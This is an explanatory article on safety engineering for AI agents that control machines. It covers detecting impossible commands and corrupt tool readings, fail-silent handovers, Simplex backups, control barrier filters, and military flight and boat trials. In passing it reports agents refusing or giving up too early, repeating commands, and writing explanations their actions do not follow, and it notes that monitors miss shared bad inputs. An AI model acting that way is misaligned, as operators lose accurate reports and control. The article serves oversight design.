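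Robot models can be trained to detect commands that are impossible to carry out. Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Do What?*, trained a model on simulated tasks in which some commands named absent objects, either plausible ones (a safe instead of a jar) or absurd ones (an elephant). On nine tasks, the trained model detected every plausible false premise and about 96% of the absurd ones. The baseline detected none, as expected, since it had never seen such commands. The trained model succeeded on 42.7% of valid commands and the baseline on 38.7%, a difference well within the noise. That comparison can't rule out unnecessary refusals, because refusing a valid command and botching it both count as failures.

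When an instruction contained a plausible error, the model suggested the object that was there, and it earned credit for switching to the correct object. That is helpful when there is one jar on the table, but an agent working with a six-valve tank should wait for the operator to confirm which valve to close.

*RationalVLA* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that directs a separate movement policy and was trained with over 14,000 defective instructions. For a valid command, the language model outputs an "act" signal that carries the goal. For a defective one, it outputs a "reject" signal that becomes a string of zeros and stops the arm. In tests on a real robot, each trial gave an impossible command and then a valid one. The system completed the valid task in 80.0% of trials, compared with 8.3% for the same kind of movement policy with GPT-4o filtering the commands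 first.

That gap is limited evidence about refusal because the valid commands were in unfamiliar wording, such as "Elevate the Citrullus lanatus specimen" for lifting a watermelon. Even on tasks with odd wording but no impossible command, the two systems scored 85.0% and 16.7%. The simulation results allow a rough check, though the training data may have differed between the two conditions.

| System | Tasks completed out of five, valid commands only | After an impossible command |
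|---|---|---|
| Movement policy alone | 1.42 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o as a filter | 1.42 | 1.30 |
| Song and colleagues' system | 2.48 | 2.26 |

The filter lost 0.12 tasks to the impossible command and the trained system lost 0.22, so the filter limited the damage at least as well. Most of the trained system's advantage came from understanding the valid commands. A separate filter may therefore be a reasonable choice for a plant whose operators use standard wording, and engineers can test it on its own.

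A refusal option can also make an agent give up too soon. *VLN-NF* (2026) gave navigating agents instructions to find objects that didn't exist, and found that adding a "not found" action could lead them to stop before they had searched properly. The agent at the tank can look up a list of valves in a second, but a robot sent to find a leaking valve has to search the plant before it can conclude there is no leak.

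### Corrupt results from tools

The 48% reading is harder to catch than a missing valve because its form is valid. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested this kind of fault on six models in 24 simulated office, trading, travel and vehicle-control tasks. Each faulty run had one bad tool call. In three of the four fault types, the tool returned an explicit error. In the fourth, it returned a well-formed but false result, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing. A language model then judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

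Agents gave warnings in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of runs with a false result. They also gave warnings in 26.8% of runs where nothing was wrong. If one result in 100 were corrupt and these rates held, only about 2% of the warnings would concern a corrupt result.

Kraishan found that telling models to check every result barely changed how often they detected false ones. The rate was 59.6% with the instruction and 60.6% without it, though the test covered only one pair of models. Models that reason at length before acting noticed faults less often than their ordinary counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next action more often and recovered about equally often. Yeke and colleagues similarly found that GPT-5.4 Mini declined 14.2% of instructions with no extra reasoning and 9.8% at the highest reasoning setting. They suggest that more reasoning may help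 a model construct a workaround.

After a false result, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 22.2% of runs, usually with changed details. Repeating a database query is harmless, but an agent that sends "add 500 litres" three times because the first confirmation looked odd puts 1,500 litres into the tank. Commands to equipment should therefore specify a final state, such as "fill to 75%", so that sending them twice has the same effect as sending them once.

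A residual test outside the agent would have caught the 48% reading by comparing it with the 80% predicted from the inflow, whether or not the agent checked the reading itself. The test needs a flow meter that doesn't share the database's fault.

### Agents in industrial plants

Research on process plants has mostly studied equipment faults, so the rates above from robots and software tasks are the best available guide to how a plant agent would handle contradictory instructions. The plant research is more useful for deciding what to put between the agent and the valves.

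A plant normally has a basic control system that regulates it and an independent safety system that acts on specified hazards. *OperAItor* (2026) points out that neither necessarily determines the best corrective action after a fault. Operators usually make that decision, and researchers want agents to help with it. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) treats the language model as a planner that can only propose actions. A separate validator, based on rules or a simulation, must accept each proposal before it is carried out. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (2025) describes a version that first tests each corrective action on a virtual copy of the plant.

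This arrangement would stop an agent from opening valve 1 on a tank that the simulation shows is full. It is weaker against the other conflicts. If the simulation starts from the same false 48%, the validator will approve another 40 minutes of filling, although the tank will overflow in 20. If the agent silently replaces valve 7 with valve 4, the validator may find that closing valve 4 is safe, even though nobody asked for it. Besides the agent's proposal, the validator needs the operator's original words and its own source of plant data.

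### Asking only works if the process can wait

In all four cases, asking a person is safe only if the answer arrives before the tank overflows, because the tank keeps filling while the agent waits. The time available is the distance to the limit divided by the rate of change. If an answer takes ten minutes, the agent can safely ask at 70% full, when the tank is 30 minutes from overflowing, but not at 95%, when it is five minutes away.

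When the level is in dispute, the agent should use the figure that leaves less time. A level of 48% would leave 52 minutes and a level of 80% would leave 20, so the agent should assume it has 20 minutes, minus the time the valve takes to close.

The agent should often close the inlet before asking the operator what to do. This works here because a tank with its valves shut can stay as it is for hours. If the liquid were cooling water for a reactor that produces its own heat, closing the valve would create a different danger, overheating, and probably leave less time to respond. Similarly, the invented aircraft can circle while an operator thinks, but it can't stop in the air.

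The warehouse robot in Or's review shows how quickly waiting uses up the margin. Its stopping distance is

d = vτ + v²/(2a) + m

where v is its speed, τ the delay before it reacts, a its braking rate and m a safety margin. At 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds and braking of 1.6 metres per second squared, the terms are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.20 metres. Each extra second of delay adds 1.2 metres, so a robot that keeps rolling for five seconds while a language model composes a question needs another 6 metres of clear floor. The thinking time counts even if the agent never contacts anyone. Vyas and colleagues list it among the limits on deployment, and *From Detection to Action* (2026) makes speed one of its main research questions.

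Every question therefore needs a deadline and an action to take if no answer arrives. It should also include the evidence. A tired operator might type yes to "Close valve 7?", but "There is no valve 7. Valves 1 and 4 are open. Which should I close?" shows the mistake.

### An explanation does not bind the action

Suppose the agent at the tank writes, "The level reading looks wrong, so I will proceed with caution", and then keeps valve 1 open for another 40 minutes. The explanation and the command are separate outputs, and nothing in an ordinary language model forces the command to follow from the explanation. An operator reading the log would reasonably believe that the agent had dealt with the problem.

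In Kraishan's experiments, agents that treated a result as a problem reached the right final state in 55.6% of runs, and those that didn't reached it in 55.7%. This comparison is biased against noticing, because false results were both the hardest faults to notice and among the easiest to recover from. Among runs with the same type of fault, noticing was associated with better recovery, but the link weakened and was no longer statistically significant once Kraishan also accounted for which model was running. Kraishan cites earlier experiments in which reasoning models only sometimes mentioned the hints that had swayed their answers, so a model's written account can be incomplete and may not help it recover.

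*Do What You Say* (2025) tries to reduce the mismatch between the plan a robot writes and the movements it then makes. For each step of the plan, the system generates ten candidate movements, simulates them all, and has GPT-4o pick one whose outcome matches the text. This makes the robot more likely to follow its plan, even when the plan is wrong because it overlooked a conflict in the instructions.

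A better test is to run the same situation with and without the conflict and compare the commands, as Hou and colleagues did. If valve 1 stays open equally long in both runs, the warning made no difference. One pair of runs isn't enough, because agents vary from run to run. In Kraishan's tests, two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

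Engineers can also build the connection themselves by having the agent report conflicts in a fixed field, such as "level: disputed". Conventional software would then block every command that relies on the level until someone resolves the conflict. Song and colleagues' reject signal does this for a whole instruction, since the output that records the refusal also stops the arm. Neither method helps with a conflict the agent doesn't report, and in Kraishan's tests agents let 41% of the false results pass.

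## Falling silent and handing over control

The simplest way to keep an agent's wrong command from reaching a machine is to send no command. A fail-silent component stops transmitting when it detects a fault, so the receiver must be able to operate without it. On the invented aircraft, the receiver is a conventional autopilot, which takes over when the learned controller stops sending throttle and elevator commands.

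### How a component falls silent

The usual building block is a self-checking pair, two computers that run the same program on the same inputs. With a watchdog and a receiver added, it works like this:

1. Both computers take in identical copies of the readings, and each calculates a command.
2. A comparator checks the two commands against each other. If they match, it passes one on.
3. If they differ, the comparator disconnects the pair from the network. It can't tell which computer is right, so it uses neither.
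4. A watchdog, which is a timer with its own clock, checks when the messages leave. It disconnects the pair if a message is late or if too many go out. A late command fits a situation that has passed, and a computer that transmits constantly can block everyone else's messages.
5. The autopilot expects a message every tenth of a second. After three missing messages in a row, it treats the controller as failed and takes over.

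The number of missing messages in the last step is a compromise. Acting on just one would trigger a takeover every time there was brief interference, while waiting for ten would take a full second, and in the worst case the aircraft goes from cruise to a stall in 1.2 seconds.

The controller also has to transmit even when the throttle setting hasn't changed. Otherwise, silence could mean either steady flight or a failed computer.

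### The faults that get through

If faults occur at a rate λ and the checks catch a fraction c of them (the detection coverage), the rate of undetected failures is

λ × (1 − c)

If a system has one fault per 1,000 hours and its checks detect 99% of faults, the rate of undetected failures is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per hour, or one per 100,000 hours. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives one per billion flight hours as commercial aviation's threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure. The checks could miss only one fault in a million to reach that rate by detection alone. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would have to inject about three million representative faults and the checks would have to detect every one.

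In the same 100,000 hours, the checks catch 99 faults, and each one leads to a handover. If one handover in 50 goes wrong, that adds about two failures, twice as many as the undetected faults cause. Past a certain point, then, improving whatever receives control increases safety more than improving detection does.

### Why two copies of a model agree

Suppose ice keeps both airspeed probes reading 30 metres per second while the true speed is 20. Both computers receive 30, run the same network with the same weights, and reduce the throttle by the same amount. The comparator finds that the outputs match and passes the command on. It can detect a miscalculation by one computer, such as one caused by radiation flipping a bit in its memory, but not a wrong input that both computers share.

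This makes the coverage figure misleading for a learned agent. Suppose hardware faults and harmful bad inputs each occur once per 1,000 hours, and the comparison catches 99% of the hardware faults but none of the bad inputs. Overall coverage is then 49.5%, and an undetected failure occurs about every 990 hours, compared with every 100,000 hours for hardware faults alone.

If each computer had its own probe, the system would detect ice on one probe but not ice on both at once, and ordinary differences between healthy probes would cause false alarms. Training the second network separately has limited benefit, because networks trained on similar data often make the same mistakes. The input checks therefore also need to be able to silence the agent.

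Even as a hardware check, the comparison can show a mismatch between two healthy copies. Graphics chips can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the last digits. If the network gives two manoeuvres nearly equal scores, that change can make the copies choose differently. Engineers can keep the order of the arithmetic constant or compare the scores within a tolerance.

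### An F-16 safety system that switches itself off

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It contains no learned components, but its designers had to decide what it should do when its data were bad.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) describes how the system works. The system locates the aircraft on a stored map of terrain heights and reduces the ground ahead to a profile of its highest points. It then predicts the path of a recovery, in which the aircraft rolls level and pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). If any part of that path touches the profile, the system flies the recovery.

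According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the designers set the system to activate with only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time left, after finding that pilots don't like to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from the ground. At 400 knots an aircraft covers 50 to 165 metres in 0.25 to 0.8 seconds, so a position error of 100 metres could make the recovery too late or trigger an unnecessary one.

Auto GCAS's navigation and map functions can run on ordinary avionics with no duplicate, but the part that commands the recovery has to run in the redundant flight control system. That system also hosts integrity monitors that check the health of everything else and determine whether an automatic recovery is safe. *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, a NASA and University of Tulsa presentation by Hook and Skoog, shows integrity checks in both the decision to evade and the command to do it.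 If the data fail these checks, Auto GCAS doesn't fly the recovery.

This follows from three requirements that Griffin and colleagues list in order of precedence:

- do no harm, meaning that the system must not cause an accident;
- do not interfere with the pilot's mission;
- prevent collisions with the ground.

A higher requirement overrides a lower one, and preventing collisions ranks last. If an attempt to prevent a collision might harm the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission, the system goes inactive. This order makes sense because an inactive Auto GCAS leaves the pilot with an ordinary F-16, while an active one with a false position could pull 5 g without warning and can cancel the pilot's control inputs while it does so. Going inactive also gives up little protection if faults are rare. In a hypothetical case where the data are bad for one flight hour in 1,000,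 the loss is only about 0.1% of the protection.

A pilot can die if Auto GCAS falls silent when it is needed. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor called "two recover" over the radio three times. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. If its data had failed the checks at that moment, only the radio calls and the cockpit's spoken warnings would have remained, and an unconscious pilot can't act on either. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

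LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, recommend a similar rule for light civil aircraft. The system should revert to standby if its position, altitude or airspeed data become too inaccurate, and the pilot has to know immediately that the protection is gone. But they also argue that once a crash is imminent, the system need only do better than an average pilot would in the time left. By that reasoning, a recovery based on doubtful data could be better than none when the pilot is unconscious. Hook and Skoog's newer design moves in this direction by adding a second switch for degraded data, so that some safety monitors can keep working in an emergency.

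The agent must also detect the problem before it can fall silent. Checking that a computer works would not reveal that a hill is missing from the map it stores. One possible cross-check uses a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly. If satellite navigation puts the aircraft at 2,000 metres and the map puts the ground at 500, the altimeter should read 1,500. A reading of 900 means at least one of the three sources is wrong.

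### Limits on agents that fly jets

Auto GCAS can switch itself off because a pilot is already flying the aircraft. When a learned agent is flying and switches itself off, another controller has to take over. Two US military test aircraft show how this can work.

The XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet, made a three-hour flight on 25 July 2023 with machine-learning agents in control. It was the first such flight for this type of aircraft, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*. The agents commanded roll rate, throttle and load factor (how hard the aircraft pulls, in g). *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas), a hazard analysis by an Air Force test squadron and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes the safeguards.

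The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that has carried learned agents since late 2022. The Air Current reports that the aircraft's "safety trips" date from the 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of what such trips can monitor, such as airspeed, roll rate, load factor and the angle of the airflow. The limits confine the aircraft to a smaller range of flight conditions than a normal F-16 can handle, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover.

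| | XQ-58A | X-62A |
|---|---|---|
| People aboard | None | Safety pilot and a second crew member |
| Limits that disable the agent | Speed and altitude, with duplicate limits in the agent's own software | Over 200 |
| Manual override | Remote pilot can disable the agent at any time | Safety pilot can take control at any time |
| First response | Flight computer levels the wings and nose and holds the current speed | Flight control system stabilises the aircraft |
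| Final receiver | Remote pilot | Safety pilot |

The XQ-58A also had command limiters, which clipped each of the agent's commands to a permitted range. Bowers and Thomas found that the limiters could not stop unsafe combinations of commands. For example, idle throttle and a hard pull may each be within limits, but together they can slow an aircraft until it stalls. The limiters also kept no record of earlier commands, so the agent could have rocked the aircraft from side to side in growing swings while keeping every command within the permitted range.

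Their analysis also found a problem with the trips. The test team couldn't easily change the speed and altitude limits, so they could only test the automatic cut-off by flying the aircraft to the real limits. With an adjustable limit, they could have set a false floor at, say, 5,000 metres and checked the cut-off well above the ground.

A filter that accounts for the aircraft's motion can address the problem of combinations. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes one that engineers flew on the X-62A. It completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. A human supplied the commands in those tests, so they don't show how well the filter would handle the kinds of commands a learned agent tends to give.

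None of these limits requires the agent to fly like a person, so a strange manoeuvre within them won't set off a trip. In the autumn of 2025, the Air Force's Have Remy project flew at least five missile-evasion agents on the X-62A. A flight test engineer told Aerospace America that one of them turned left by banking right and pushing the nose away, which lifted the crew out of their seats.

A false reading may also fail to set off an envelope trip. On the invented aircraft, a trip set at 20 metres per second would not activate while both airspeed probes were frozen at 30, because it would read the same probes as the agent. A trip protects against bad inputs only if it has its own data source, such as an airspeed estimate from pitch and power.

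### How long the receiver needs

LeClair and colleagues report that civil guidance on collision warnings between aircraft assumes a pilot takes five seconds to respond. They also give the US Air Force test community's rules of thumb for dives towards the ground. More than eight seconds of spare reaction time is routine, less than four is medium risk and less than 2.5 is high risk. Below 1.5 seconds, the aircraft needs a trusted automatic recovery system. Those figures are for alert test crews who planned the dive, so someone who has been watching an agent fly for an hour should get more time.

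Suppose the invented aircraft's controller falls silent and control passes directly to a remote pilot. Detecting the silence takes 0.3 seconds, sending the alert takes 0.5, the pilot takes 5 to react, and sending the command back takes another 0.5, for a total of 6.3 seconds. If the aircraft were on approach at a height of 20 metres and descending at 5 metres per second, it would reach the ground in 4 seconds, before the pilot's command arrived.

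Tripping earlier leaves more time for the handover but causes false alarms. If the aircraft is losing 1 metre per second of speed every second, a handover that takes 6.3 seconds has to begin at 24.3 metres per second to finish before the stall at 18, and that is only 0.7 below the 25 an operator might reasonably ask for. Griffin and colleagues explain that the F-16's older ground warnings had to sound early enough for a pilot to react, which often produced so many needless warnings that pilots learned to ignore them. An autopilot that takes over in 0.3 seconds could wait until 18.3 metres per second, plus whatever margin it needs to add power.

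This is why both test aircraft stabilise themselves before a person takes over. Even then, Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly improve. A pilot who grabbed the controls during those first moments might interrupt the recovery.

### What the new pilot has to know

When an autopilot hands over control, the first problem is making clear who is flying. *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems* (Hook, Clark and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which researchers deliberately fed a small drone's autopilot unreliable position data. A monitor compared each position with the previous one and switched control to a human pilot when the jump was too large. It tripped several times on every flight, and the switches became so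 routine that at times it was unclear whether the pilot or the autopilot had control. The researchers also tried delaying the alert, and concluded that it has to be prompt and hard to miss.

Some pilots in Auto GCAS flight tests made the opposite mistake. They believed they had flown a recovery themselves, and learned only afterwards that the system had started it slightly before they did. On the XQ-58A, the remote pilot's display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but Bowers and Thomas found that the agent was not always in control when it was. They recommended a separate, unambiguous indication of when the agent is in control.

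The pilot also needs to know which data to distrust. A pilot who takes over because both probes have iced up and then flies by the same airspeed display will repeat the agent's mistake. A useful handover message for the invented aircraft might read: "You have control. Airspeed unreliable. Wings level at 500 metres, cruise power set." It gives the pilot a safe condition to maintain while working out the rest. LeClair and colleagues add that a terrain warning should stay on as long as the danger lasts, even if the pilot has disconnected the automatic recovery.

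The event that makes the agent fall silent may also leave the person unable to take over. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues list a distracted, overloaded, disoriented or unconscious pilot among the conditions that could lead to a hazard in their proposed flight test. An agent's violent manoeuvre could cause several of those conditions just before it trips a limit. The fallback should therefore keep flying until the pilot confirms the takeover, with a plan in case the pilot never does.

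### Functions that can't go silent

Whether a function can safely fall silent depends on what the machine does between the function's last command and the first command from the person or system that takes over. On the F-16, Auto GCAS can go inactive because the flight control computer beneath it keeps the aircraft stable and moves the control surfaces. That computer has no such fallback, so on older F-16s it has four redundant branches. A learned agent in its place would also have to keep working without interruption. So would an agent that steers a car, because at 30 metres per second the car would travel 150 metres, possibly through a bend, if the driver took five seconds to react.

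A fallback that works when one agent falls silent may not work when several do. On the A400M, locking an engine at idle was reasonable when one engine was faulty but disastrous when three were. Aircraft that share a learned model can also fall silent together. If one remote pilot supervises four of them and all four lose satellite navigation in the same minute, the pilot receives four handovers at once, and the last aircraft in the queue has to fly without help until the other three are safe.

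## Moving to a safe state under a trusted backup

The trips on the XQ-58A and X-62A work because a pilot is ready to take over. Many machines have nobody aboard and nobody watching closely enough to step in within seconds. They need a second controller, simple enough for engineers to verify, that can bring them to a safe state without human help.

### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for this is called Simplex. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, credit it to the computer scientist Lui Sha, who is one of the paper's co-authors. On an uncrewed boat with a learned agent at the helm, it has four parts:

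- the agent, which nobody has verified, proposes throttle and rudder commands;
- the backup controller works out a safe command at the same time, such as running the engine in reverse until the boat stops;
- the monitor checks how close the boat is to breaking a safety limit;
- the switch passes on either the agent's command or the backup's.

Simplex, a form of run-time assurance, suits learned agents because its safety argument doesn't depend on how the agent works. Engineers verify the other three parts once, and can then retrain or replace the agent without repeating the work. In their tutorial on run-time assurance, Hobbs and colleagues warn that this is no substitute for having some confidence in the agent. If the agent often steers toward danger, the backup will be in control much of the time.

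The tutorial describes two approaches to the backup. The first requires extensive verification of the backup, the monitor and the switch. The second assumes nothing about the backup in advance. Instead, the computer simulates the backup's manoeuvre during the voyage, stores the latest one that was safe in simulation, and can revert to it at any time.

ASTM F3269, an industry standard for run-time assurance on unmanned aircraft, allows for several backups, such as one to avoid the ground and one to avoid other aircraft. Both may be needed at once, and they may conflict if avoiding the ground requires a climb but avoiding another aircraft requires a descent. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the best way to design for this is still a research question. One approach is to combine the two systems so that the software accounts for both dangers before choosing a manoeuvre.

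### States the backup can still save

A boat 10 metres from a pier and moving towards it at 15 metres per second is still within its safety limits, because it hasn't hit anything, but it is certain to crash. A monitor that checks only whether the limit has been broken would act too late.

Hobbs and colleagues separate the states that satisfy the limits now from the smaller set of states that can go on satisfying them. For a Simplex design, a state belongs to the smaller set if the backup, taking over at once, would keep the system within its limits from then on. These are the recoverable states. If d is the distance to the pier, v the speed and a the backup's deceleration, the boat is recoverable when

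d ≥ v²/(2a)

At 15 metres per second with a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, that is 225/3 = 75 metres. (Water resistance makes a real boat's deceleration vary with speed, but a constant is close enough to show the method.)

The set depends on the backup as much as on the boat. If the backup only idled the engine, the boat would coast, decelerating at perhaps 0.5 m/s², and would need 225 metres to stop. A weak backup is easy to verify but leaves the agent much less room to operate.

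For many machines, no short formula describes the recoverable states. The computer can instead simulate the backup from the current state several times a second, checking that the predicted path stays within all limits and ends in a condition the machine can hold indefinitely. That condition is usually standing still for a car or boat, and may be circling in clear air for a fixed-wing aircraft. Auto GCAS on the F-16 predicts its own recovery in much this way.

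The simulation checks only a finite number of points along the path. At 15 metres per second, checking every half second leaves 7.5 metres between points, so the simulation could miss a buoy between them. Longer predictions are also less accurate, because small errors in the starting state grow.

### When to switch

The monitor has to act while the boat is still recoverable, and it can't act instantly. Suppose the software takes half a second between checks and another half-second to confirm the result, and the engine takes a second to go into reverse. The delay, τ, is 2 seconds, during which the boat covers 30 metres. The monitor should therefore switch when the distance to the pier falls to

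d = vτ + v²/(2a) = 30 + 75 = 105 metres

This is the warehouse robot's stopping formula without the safety margin. It assumes that the boat holds its speed during the delay, but the agent, which may have caused the alarm, is still in control then. The full rule is to switch if any command the agent could give during the delay would take the boat out of the recoverable set. For this boat, the worst command is full throttle.

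| Assumption | Distance at which to switch |
|---|---|
| Steady speed, 2-second delay, deceleration of 1.5 | 105 m |
| Delay of 3 seconds | 120 m |
| Deceleration of only 1.2 | 124 m |
| Agent accelerates at 1 m/s² during the delay | 128 m |
| All three changes together | 185 m |

If a designer prepares for every bad case at once, the boat can't come within 185 metres of anything at full speed. The required distance shrinks quickly at lower speeds, though. Under the first row's assumptions, a boat moving at 3 metres per second needs only 9 metres.

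How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the consequences of an unnecessary intervention. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lifts with fighter jets. If lift doors stay open for no reason, passengers can take the stairs. One pilot told researchers that a single needless recovery on the F-16 would probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off.

The switch also needs a rule for giving control back. In an unlatched design, the agent regains control as soon as the boat is outside the switching distance. That distance shrinks as the boat slows, so the agent may get control back within a second or two, accelerate, and trigger the backup again. The engine then alternates between forward and reverse. A latched design leaves the backup in charge until some separate condition holds, such as a clear course or an operator's approval. Latching makes more sense when the cause is a bad input, because the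 input will probably still be bad a second later. However, a latched boat may sit still for a long time before someone releases it.

### Filtering commands instead of switching

A switch is abrupt, since the agent has full control at 106 metres and none at 104. A filter changes the agent's command slightly at first and more as the danger gets closer.

Many filters use a control barrier function, written h(x), which measures how much margin a state x has left. It is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at the edge. For the boat, leaving out the 2-second delay, h = d − v²/(2a). The filter permits only commands that satisfy

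dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a constant chosen by the designer. With plenty of margin, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all, so the boat never crosses. Among the commands that meet the condition, the filter usually picks the one closest to what the agent asked for.

If b is the boat's deceleration, then dh/dt = −v + vb/a, and the condition becomes

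b ≥ a(1 − αh/v)

The table shows the result for a boat moving at 15 metres per second, with α set to 0.25 per second.

| Distance to the pier | Margin h | What the filter requires |
|---|---|---|
| 195 m | 120 m | Acceleration of no more than 1.5 m/s² |
| 135 m | 60 m | No acceleration |
| 105 m | 30 m | Braking at 0.75 m/s² or more |
| 75 m | 0 m | Braking at the full 1.5 m/s² |

An agent that was already slowing down for the pier might never notice the filter, because its own commands would satisfy the condition.

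The flight tests on the X-62A reported in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* are, as far as the paper's researchers know, the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. The paper appeared in 2026, but the five flights took place in September 2024. The system, called Guardrails, doesn't search for the closest permitted command, because the derivatives this needs are expensive to compute for a model with many variables. It mixes two commands instead:

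command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The backup's share of control is λ = e^(−βh), where h is the margin and β sets how sharply the backup takes over. If the boat used this formula with β at 0.05 per metre, the backup's share would be about 5% with 60 metres of margin, about 50% with 14 metres and 100% with none. On the aircraft, the backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn.

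In one test, the pilot tried to fly through a floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between them, and the pilot kept some control throughout. When the pilot pushed against the floor, the aircraft bounced gently up and down because the backup's share of control changed with the margin. The engineers could have damped the bouncing by giving the backup more authority near the limit, but they chose to leave that authority with the pilot.

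The tests also exposed the drawbacks of a simple model. Guardrails kept its commanded load factor between 0.2 and 4 g, but the measured value exceeded those limits by fractions of a g because the real aircraft's response was more complicated than the model's. The model also left out wind and changes in airspeed. Some tests involved rapid losses of speed, and the paper suggests adding limits on pitch and the angle of the airflow in future. A filter limits only the quantities engineers have written into it, so an aircraft can stay above its altitude floor while it slows towards a stall.

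### A monitor that reads the same false inputs

Both the switch and the filter calculate the margin from measurements. Suppose the boat's radar reading freezes at 150 metres while the boat heads for a moored ship at 15 metres per second. The monitor requires 105 metres and reads 150, so it leaves the agent in control. Three seconds later the true distance falls below 105 metres, and seven seconds after that the boat hits the ship while the monitor still shows a margin of 45 metres.

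The proof that the backup could stop the boat was correct, but it applied to a boat 150 metres away. The monitor may have made matters worse if the owners let an unverified agent run at full speed near other ships because the monitor was there.

Bad data can also make the backup itself dangerous. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a failure in the F-16's inertial navigation system could lead Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS has integrity checks partly to prevent this. It also helps to choose a backup that needs few inputs. For example, reversing a boat's engine doesn't require knowing the boat's position, as steering round an obstacle would.

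The stronger remedy is to give the monitor its own sensor and its own method. Bansal and colleagues describe an earlier design for cars, Perception Simplex, that does this. A learned system detects obstacles and drives. Alongside it, a conventional program groups the distance measurements from a lidar, a sensor that measures range with laser pulses, and detects obstacles without any learning. Its developers worked out the conditions in which it is guaranteed to detect an object. At distance x, the object's height y has to satisfy

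y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program's settings. If the learned system misses an obstacle that the lidar program detects, the car brakes to a stop.

The guarantee limits the car's speed, because the car must be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. The boat's speed would be limited in the same way. With made-up values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, detection of an object 0.8 metres high is certain only within 60 metres. With the same 2-second delay and braking as before, the boat could go no faster than 10.7 metres per second.

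Independent sensing has drawbacks besides the cost of the hardware. The second detector raises false alarms too, and its only response is a full stop. If it stopped each boat needlessly once in 100 hours, a fleet of 30 would have a needless stop about every three hours. It also detects only whether an obstacle exists, so it can't tell a buoy from a swimmer. The independence is also easily lost, since sea spray could blind the lidar and the camera together, just as rain and condensation blocked both of Watchkeeper's probes.

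*Synergistic Simplex* tries to reduce unnecessary stops by letting the learned system propose a second action. When the safety software rejects an action, it sends the learned system the limit that the action would break and requests another. It stops the car only if the second action fails too. Recalculating adds delay, and a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 7.5 metres in an extra half-second, so the software has to send the request earlier.

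The other, more contentious change lets the safety software use the learned system's lane markings to help judge whether an obstacle is in the car's path. Safety standards normally forbid safety software to use unverified output from a learned component, but Bansal and colleagues argue that some uses are acceptable. They count lane detection and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output.

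That definition works for a fault inside one of the two programs. It is less convincing for a bad input, because two functions can count as independent even when they read the same sensor. A frozen camera image could hide a pedestrian from the obstacle detector and also put the lane in the wrong place. The lidar would still detect the pedestrian, but the safety software might dismiss them as being outside the lane.

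### Three US Navy trials in 2025

A stopped boat may not be safe, although every calculation so far has assumed it is. In a current of half a metre per second, about one knot, it drifts 1.8 kilometres in an hour. It may also be where other vessels don't expect an obstacle. Three US Navy trials of uncrewed boats off California in 2025 are relevant here, and the incidents in them had different causes.

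In May, the Navy tried to launch 30 boats running Lattice, autonomy software made by the defence company Anduril, and more than a dozen failed (Loizos, 2025, *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*). A Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown* states that the boats "rejected their inputs and automatically idled", which left them dead in the water and a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise. Crews towed them in overnight, finishing at 9 a.m. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if the software configuration wasn't corrected and checked immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

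If the Journal's account is right, the boats idled because the software rejected its inputs. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, summarising the same article, reports that the boats idled because they didn't follow their instructions, which could be the same event described from the operators' side. None of these accounts identifies the inputs or explains the rejection. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* summarises Anduril's response, which attributes the towing of several uncrewed vessels to a software fault that engineers fixed before testing resumed. This suggests that the inputs may have been valid and the software wrong to reject them.

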